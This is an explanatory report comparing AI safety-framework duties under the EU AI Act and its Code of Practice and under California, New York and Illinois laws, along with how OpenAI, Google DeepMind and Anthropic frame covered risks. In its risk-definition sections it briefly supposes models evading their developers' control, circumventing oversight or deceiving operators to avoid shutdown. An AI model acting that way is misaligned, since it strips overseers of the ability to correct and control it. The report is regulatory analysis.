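# Meeting Several AI Safety-Framework Laws with One Document

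## The laws and pledges that require a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses, limits and governs severe risks from its models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks without human direction, or escape its developer's control. A few companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and a larger group pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover many of the same topics. The largest developers are subject to all of these laws, which differ in their wording, their dates and the authority developers report to.

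### How a rule in a framework works

A framework consists largely of conditional promises. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help people make biological weapons. It first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability above which it would treat the model as dangerous. For example, the threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic laboratory training enough help to produce a known pathogen. The developer then commits to testing the model before release and at fixed points during training. In these tests, biologists check whether people who use the model do markedly better on relevant tasks than people who have only a search engine. If they do not, the developer releases the model with its ordinary protections. If they do, the developer must have stronger safeguards working before it releases the model. It might have to filter out answers about dangerous pathogens,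 restrict some functions to vetted laboratories, and tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

The developer makes this promise before it knows the test result, and before a launch date gives anyone a reason to read the result generously. But the developer also picks the threshold and designs the test, and the laws mostly leave those choices to it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews both before deploying a model, but the statute does not set the thresholds. Under the European counterpart, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU Code", reproduced in Zacherl's 2025 *Code of Practice*), the developer defines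 and justifies tiers of risk, describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both were company policies that the companies could rewrite at will.

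The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul Commitments") came next. The governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, announced them in May 2024. Companies that joined promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it when a risk would become intolerable. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. It also puts the Seoul Commitments among the lightest of the nine, probably because AI firms negotiated over the text in the weeks before the summit. The pledge is not legally binding, and no authority receives the frameworks.

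In the same year, California's legislature tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. CSIS sees a pattern across the American states in which the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

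The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. The act therefore makes frameworks compulsory.

The large developers therefore had a document to start from when the first of these laws arrived. California requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in a guide to the four laws, updated in July 2026, that this makes the company's own commitments legally binding, with fines for breaking them. If a statement of intent that a policy team wrote in 2023 is still in the current text, it may now be an enforceable duty.

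### The AI Act and the EU Code

European law has two layers here, the AI Act and the EU Code, which are often confused. The Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, directly binds any company that places a covered model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of "systemic-risk models", roughly those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting training computation). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Article 55 does not mention a safety framework, and METR lists frameworks only under the EU Code.

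Independent experts drafted the EU Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic-risk models. A developer that signs it commits to writing a framework, following it and keeping it up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer must give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of its final confirmation. The developer has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office should have it about a week before release at the latest.

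Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. However, the Code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it then loses this easier way to demonstrate compliance and is still bound by Article 55.

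A company that does not sign the EU Code must show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". In practice, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the EU Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. So even a company that rejects the EU Code may well write a document organised around it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This accusation overstates the legal position, though the incentives strongly favour signing.

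Most of the leading Western developers signed. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole text, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list. Many of the 21 are small companies with no systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of frameworks. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

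Article 55 has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply. For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce these duties, and the Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

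### The three state laws

Each of the American laws directly requires a framework from "large frontier developers", roughly companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer must post the framework on its own website, while state agencies receive other documents.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary, normally every three months, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but it does not receive the framework itself. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and two states have modeled laws on it.

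New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the "RAISE Act") in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that she had negotiated with lawmakers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to SB 53, so a summary of the RAISE Act from before that spring may describe provisions that never took effect. The new text applies from 1 January 2027.

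From that date, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement is separate from the framework and covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts. Developers file it with an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies this office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which has already opened registration. The New York State Senate's text also allows the office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly, which would bring New York closer to the European arrangement.

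Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, with the large addition of a yearly audit by an independent third party. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers file the disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. That agency and the state's Attorney General each receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

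No federal statute requires a safety framework. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS. The three laws bind developers unless one of those efforts succeeds.

| Source of the duty | Binding? | Framework duty applies from | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments | No | Pledge of May 2024, due by February 2025 | Framework: the public |
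| AI Act, Article 55, with the EU Code | The Act binds; signing the EU Code is voluntary | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Framework: the AI Office, unredacted, from signatories |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | 1 January 2026 | Framework: the public. Internal-use risk summaries: Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | 1 January 2027 | Framework: the public. Disclosure statement: DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
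| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | 1 January 2028 (other duties from 1 January 2027) | Framework: the public. Disclosure statement: Emergency Management Agency. Audit report: the same agency and the Attorney General |

### One set of practices, several readers

A company follows one internal rule on biological weapons but has to describe it differently for different regulators. One team runs the test, another builds the filters, and the same executives decide on release in both the EU and California. The EU's AI Office expects an unredacted account with a justification for each tier of risk. California requires a public description of how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York lists the same ten and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Under Illinois's law, an auditor will check from 2028 whether the company did what it wrote.

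How serious a burden this is depends partly on which jurisdictions the document must satisfy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The topics they list are indeed nearly identical. Satisfying the European rules with the same document is harder. CSIS finds wide agreement that developers should write a framework, assess risks, mitigate them and disclose the result, but much less agreement on which models, risks and harms the document must cover. The European rules reach further than any of the state laws on all three.

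Developers have begun to show how their safety practices match the different texts. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported in July that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the EU Code, days before enforcement began. This carries a legal risk, because if a company adds a promise to its framework to satisfy the AI Office and then posts the same framework on its website to satisfy California, California can enforce that promise too.

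## Which models and developers each law covers

A developer that wants one framework for every law first has to decide which of its models the framework covers. The EU and the three states all start from the amount of computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the states. Coverage in the EU also depends on whether the model has reached the European market, while the states also consider the developer's revenue.

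### How the computation adds up

A common rule of thumb for estimating a language model's training compute is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13), or 9×10^25 FLOP. That is well over the European threshold and just under the American one.

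Developers rarely stop training a model at that point. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York and Illinois have the same rule. Suppose the developer in this example uses another 2×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks). The total reaches 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. Developers therefore need to keep a running total for each model, because an update after launch can bring it under the state laws.

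### The European test

The AI Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is generally considered general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, though a model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models, but that threshold is for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

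Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk in two ways. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for designation, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

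Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Drawing on the guidelines, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the notice may fall due before training ends, because companies usually plan a large training run's computing budget in advance. The provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider so. If it disagrees, the duties run from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that delays its safety work while waiting for an answer risks breaching them.

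The duties also depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a software interface for other companies (an API), a cloud service and a chatbot on a website. Use inside the company can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants would probably meet this test. Pure research probably would not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

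Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The one-third rule and the interpretation of internal use come from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

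### The state test

The three state laws cover "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A person who has trained such a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". In California and New York, a developer already counts if it has begun a training run and intends to pass the threshold, so it may have duties before the model is finished.

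Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Crowell & Moring conclude that the laws reach all developers whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever they are based, which in effect means every major developer in the world. New York's law explicitly covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

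A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI is included, so a small laboratory controlled by a large retailer would count as large. A start-up that first passed $500 million in 2026 would become a large developer in January 2027.

Some summaries treat the revenue test as a condition for being covered at all. CSIS, for example, describe SB 53 as covering only models from developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This is wrong. Smaller frontier developers must also:

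- publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- in California and Illinois, refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers or violations, and tell those staff about their rights.

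Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the first of these duties is easy to miss because most of the other obligations fall only on large developers. Smaller developers do not have to write a framework, summarise their risk assessments or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. The state attorneys general also cannot seek the laws' civil penalties from them, since those apply only to large developers. The lighter duties are therefore binding but weakly enforced, although in California an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size over retaliation.

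### Four invented developers

Alder has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and has $2 billion in revenue. Birch, a start-up, has trained one with 2×10^26 FLOP and has $40 million in revenue. Cedar has also trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, but its revenue is $5 billion. All three sell their models in Europe and throughout the United States. Dogwood has the same revenue as Cedar and used the same amount of training compute, but only its own staff use its model, which it developed in California.

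| Developer | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: 3×10^25 FLOP, high revenue | Yes, unless the Commission accepts an exemption | No | No | No |
| Birch: 2×10^26 FLOP, low revenue | Yes, with the same exception | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Cedar: 2×10^26 FLOP, high revenue | Yes, with the same exception | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, with framework and audit from 2028 |
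| Dogwood: 2×10^26 FLOP, high revenue, internal use only | Only if the internal use counts as placing on the market | Full duties, but no transparency report | As in California, if the model is developed or operates partly in New York | As in California, but the framework is due only from 2028, along with a yearly audit; disclosure statement only if the model is developed or operates partly in Illinois |

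No American law requires Alder or Birch to have a framework, but either would need one if it signed the EU Code. The EU's duties probably do not apply to Dogwood if its staff use the model only for research. California, however, requires the company to publish a framework that explains how it manages the risks of internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. Dogwood does not need to produce a transparency report, because the state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The EU rules generally cover more models than the state laws, but a powerful model that its developer uses only internally is an exception.

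### How many models cross each line

CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. About eighteen models were therefore above the European threshold of 10^25, and three of those were also above the American threshold of 10^26. In July, Crowell & Moring also counted only a handful of models above 10^26, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

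CSIS infers from Epoch AI's list that the revenue-based state rules would cover only xAI and OpenAI, which is probably too narrow. METR includes Google and Anthropic among the developers with obligations under these laws, although neither has a model among the three. The newest of the three came out in July 2025, which suggests that the list omits later models whose computation outsiders have too little information to estimate. The legal test depends on the computation a developer used, so the count of three is best read as a minimum.

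Developers have commercial reasons to keep training compute private, since the figure gives competitors an idea of how much they spent and how they trained the model. The laws do not force them to publish it. A transparency report under the state laws need not mention it. In the EU, the provider records its computing resources in technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office on request. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it has to protect trade secrets.

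New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will name companies, not models, but from 2027 they should show which companies accept that they are covered.

### Who falls outside the safety duties

Small but capable models are the most obvious gap. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Concern about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million, probably prompted the provision, which legislators later removed. If such a model takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train, it now falls outside the three state laws, and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to it only if the Commission designates it. Its provider must still meet the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models,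 such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, but these do not cover severe risks.

The laws also don't cover specialised models, however much computation they use. A system that only designs proteins might be dangerous if misused, but it is not a foundation model under the state laws and is probably not a general-purpose model under the AI Act. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, but the law he signed a year later does not cover them either.

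Other gaps depend on where and how a company does business. If Alder left the European market, none of these laws would apply to its model. If Birch left, no law would require it to have a framework, even if investors had given it billions of dollars, because the states consider revenue, not funding or spending. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

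New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. The New York and Illinois laws apply only to individuals and non-governmental organisations, so neither would cover a model that a government agency trains in-house.

### How the thresholds can change

The EU can change its threshold fastest. The Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act.

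California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General propose ways to manage dangerous smaller developers, though extending the law to them would still have required new legislation.

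The New York State Senate's text provides for yearly reports, starting in 2028, that can recommend amendments, and the Illinois General Assembly's text does the same starting in 2029. New York's regulator can also write rules to implement the law, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably require new legislation. The three state definitions match today but could differ if one legislature amends its definition before the others do.

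### Defining scope in a single document

The simplest solution is to apply the framework to every model that any of the laws covers. Every model that counts as a frontier model under the state laws is over the EU's 10^25 line, so this mostly means adopting the European threshold and adding models for internal use. But the company then makes promises in California about models that California does not regulate. If Cedar broke such a promise about a smaller model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the Attorney General might argue that it had violated its own framework. Cedar could reply that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and defines those risks by reference to frontier models. The statute does not clearly settle the point.

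Separate definitions reduce this risk. The document can define "EU-covered models" and "US-covered models" and state which commitments apply to each. The company then has to classify every model and check the classification after each substantial round of training.

A company could instead apply its framework to any model that might reach one of the framework's danger thresholds. This capability test follows the risk more closely and would catch a small, efficient model that the compute tests miss. But it cannot replace the legal tests, because a large developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models, including any that turn out less capable than expected.

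It is probably safest for the framework to cover every model within the legal definitions, "as amended from time to time", label the European and American commitments separately, and add a capability test for models below the thresholds. Including the test is voluntary, but it may be enforceable once the company publishes it.

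## Which risks the document must address

Once a developer knows which models its framework covers, it has to decide which harms to assess. The three states use the term "catastrophic risk", which is limited to very large harms that happen in one of a few listed ways. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and has no minimum number of deaths. Some risks fit both definitions, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. But each definition also includes harms that the other leaves out, so a list based on only one of them won't work everywhere.

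### Catastrophic risk in the three states

The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text are the same apart from punctuation and the way they write numbers. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
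- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

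The statutes set no minimum probability for a risk to be foreseeable and material. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that New York's original bill had a narrower test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 2% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic does not make an epidemic probable, but a developer would struggle to call the risk immaterial. The model also does not have to be the only cause of the harm, so a risk can count even if a group that built a weapon with the model's help would still have needed money, equipment and a laboratory.

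Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 35 would pass the threshold. Casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an attack that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in share value does not. If a hacked company spent $300 million on repairs and lost $5 billion in market value, only the $300 million would count.

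The Future of Privacy Forum's summary gives the thresholds as "50 or more" people and "at least $1 billion", but the statute uses "more than" for both. More importantly, the summary lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives. Under the statute, a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could also cause harm on the required scale.

None of the statutes defines a "single incident". Suppose an unsupervised model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, or $1.2 billion in all. A court might treat this as one incident if one copy did it in a coordinated campaign over a weekend, but probably not if unconnected users set up the 600 thefts separately over a year.

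The listed crimes include murder and theft, which normally require intent, but the statutes do not explain how to judge the intent of a piece of software. A developer would be unwise to rely on this gap, since the wording is obviously meant to cover what the model does.

The definition has three exclusions:

- **Information already available elsewhere.** The model's output does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. It is less clear what happens when a model collects scattered facts from 50 papers and turns them into a working procedure. The facts are public, but arguably not in a similar form.
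- **Lawful activity of the federal government.**
- **Harm caused in combination with other software,** if the model did not materially contribute to it.

California's whistleblower rules use a second version of the definition, which covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A safety employee in California may therefore be legally protected when reporting a danger from a smaller model that the company's framework does not have to cover.

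### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU Code breaks the AI Act's general definition of systemic risk into three essential characteristics, according to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model and their customers.

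The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off other risks, but a risk does not need to have all of them.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop or use a weapon.
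- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The list of four risks comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it, such as Meta, can propose another way of identifying systemic risks.

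Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates, for which the Code gives many examples, including risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. They then examine each candidate's nature and possible sources and decide whether it is systemic.

For example, a company with several hundred million users might ask whether its new model could make large numbers of people emotionally dependent on it. The harm would be to public health, and the number of users would make it large in scale. The company would also have to ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The risk may well be systemic if the new model is much better at getting users attached to it, but it may not be if older and weaker models create the same dependence.

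When a company identifies another systemic risk, it must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. It can set tiers of capability for this purpose, or use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

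The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That limit would keep the list of additional risks fairly short. Without it, a signatory could spend much of its effort on harms common to most AI models.

### Where the definitions differ

**Manipulation.** The EU Code covers the risk that a political group uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters and changes the result of an election. The state laws do not, because nobody dies, no property is lost and the model does nothing on the states' list. They cover manipulation only when it is a means to something else they cover. A model that ran a billion-dollar investment fraud without supervision could be committing theft by false pretence, and one that deceived its operators to avoid a shutdown would be evading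 their control.

It is unclear whether California can enforce the manipulation commitments a company includes in the framework it publishes there. The same is true of promises about models below the state threshold. However, SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, so the Attorney General might have a case if the company falsely claimed to follow its manipulation rules.

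**Cyberattacks with a human in charge.** The EU's category includes attacks in which a model helps human attackers. The states' category applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital software, but chooses the targets and runs the attack itself. Even if 60 patients died, the attack would probably fall outside the state definition. It might fall inside if a gang member gave the model a list of hospitals and left it to do the rest. The statutes do not explain how much involvement makes oversight "meaningful", so a developer should assess both kinds of attack.

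The states treat weapons differently. Expert-level help to a human who is building a biological weapon counts, however closely that person supervises the model.

**The scale of the harm.** METR's (2025) sample framework for the EU Code describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm, and does not give a number of deaths. A developer that in Europe used the states' threshold of 50 people would miss harms to fundamental rights and harms that build up gradually through many small events. Conversely, an attack that seriously injured 60 people in one American town could meet the state threshold without having a significant impact on the EU market.

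**Loss of control.** Under the EU Code, the risk is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The Code also mentions self-replication and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The state laws cover a model that evades control, but only where this could contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in losses in one incident.

**Crimes by an unsupervised model.** The states are more specific than the EU about this risk. If a user tells a model to extort money from companies and leaves it running, the user has not lost control, because the model is doing what the user wanted. The extortion might not involve a cyberattack either. A European signatory should consider a model's tendency to ignore the law as a possible source of risk, but none of the EU's four listed risks clearly covers this case. A company that built its framework only from those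 four could therefore fail to address part of the state definition.

**Accidents.** The EU's weapons category includes accidents, such as a legitimate laboratory releasing a pathogen after following a model's bad advice. The state laws refer to creating or releasing a weapon, so they probably do not cover such accidents.

### How three developers combine the lists

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest attempt to join the two definitions. It uses "systemic risk" to mean both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the AI Act, and lists the EU's four categories. It puts the parts of SB 53's definition that do not fit elsewhere under "loss of control", which includes evading the control of a developer or user and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

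Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe" and "significant" risks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint area for misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and automated AI research. It has no combined legal definition of these risks.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said it would use the framework to meet that law and other regulatory requirements. The company's announcement lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control.

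| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, categories as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (EU and states) | Named, but the tiers concentrate on biological and chemical threats | Named, but the thresholds concern attackers with low to medium resources | Named |
| Cyberattacks by humans with a model's help (EU) | Named | Named | Cyber offence named |
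| Cyberattacks by an unsupervised model (EU and states) | In the top cyber tier | No separate threshold | Cyber offence named |
| Other crimes by an unsupervised model (states) | Named under loss of control | Not named | Not named |
| Loss or evasion of control (EU and states) | Named | Covered by a threshold for stealth | Named |
| Harmful manipulation (EU) | Named, but without published tiers | Named, with an exploratory threshold | Not named |
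| Other systemic risks (EU) | General process for finding them | General process for finding them | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's definition is the broadest, although its wording is inconsistent. The more detailed version refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the state laws also count serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet the states' threshold but not this one. The omission probably matters little legally, because the detailed version only gives examples and the introduction adopts California's full definition. But a safety team that worked from the detailed version alone could set its threshold too high.

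The gap is larger for models that the company uses internally. OpenAI applies its process to them only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The state definition covers any catastrophic risk from developing, storing or using a model, which would include an employee using an unreleased model without safeguards to design a pathogen. Google DeepMind addresses this kind of misuse and concludes that background checks, access restrictions and its other basic controls are enough for now.

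OpenAI names all four types of weapon but says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to give nuclear risks a lower priority, but both legal definitions still include those risks, so the company needs a way to assess them.

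Both companies judge how much a model helps with weapons by comparing it with a baseline that excludes modern AI. OpenAI's middle tier uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. This fits the state laws well, which do not let a developer exclude a risk just because another foundation model provides the same information. However, Google DeepMind also considers what rival models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The state laws leave that decision to the developer, but the risk still falls within the definition, so the framework has to address it.

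Google DeepMind's coverage of the state laws also depends on what it means by "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining how severe harm differs from significant harm in practice. If "severe" means thousands of deaths, a cyberattack that killed 60 people would fall below the company's threshold but meet the casualty test in the state laws. Google DeepMind has added lower thresholds for significant harm from weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for cyberattacks.

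The three companies differ most on manipulation. Google DeepMind has had a threshold for it since September 2025, when it announced the third version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

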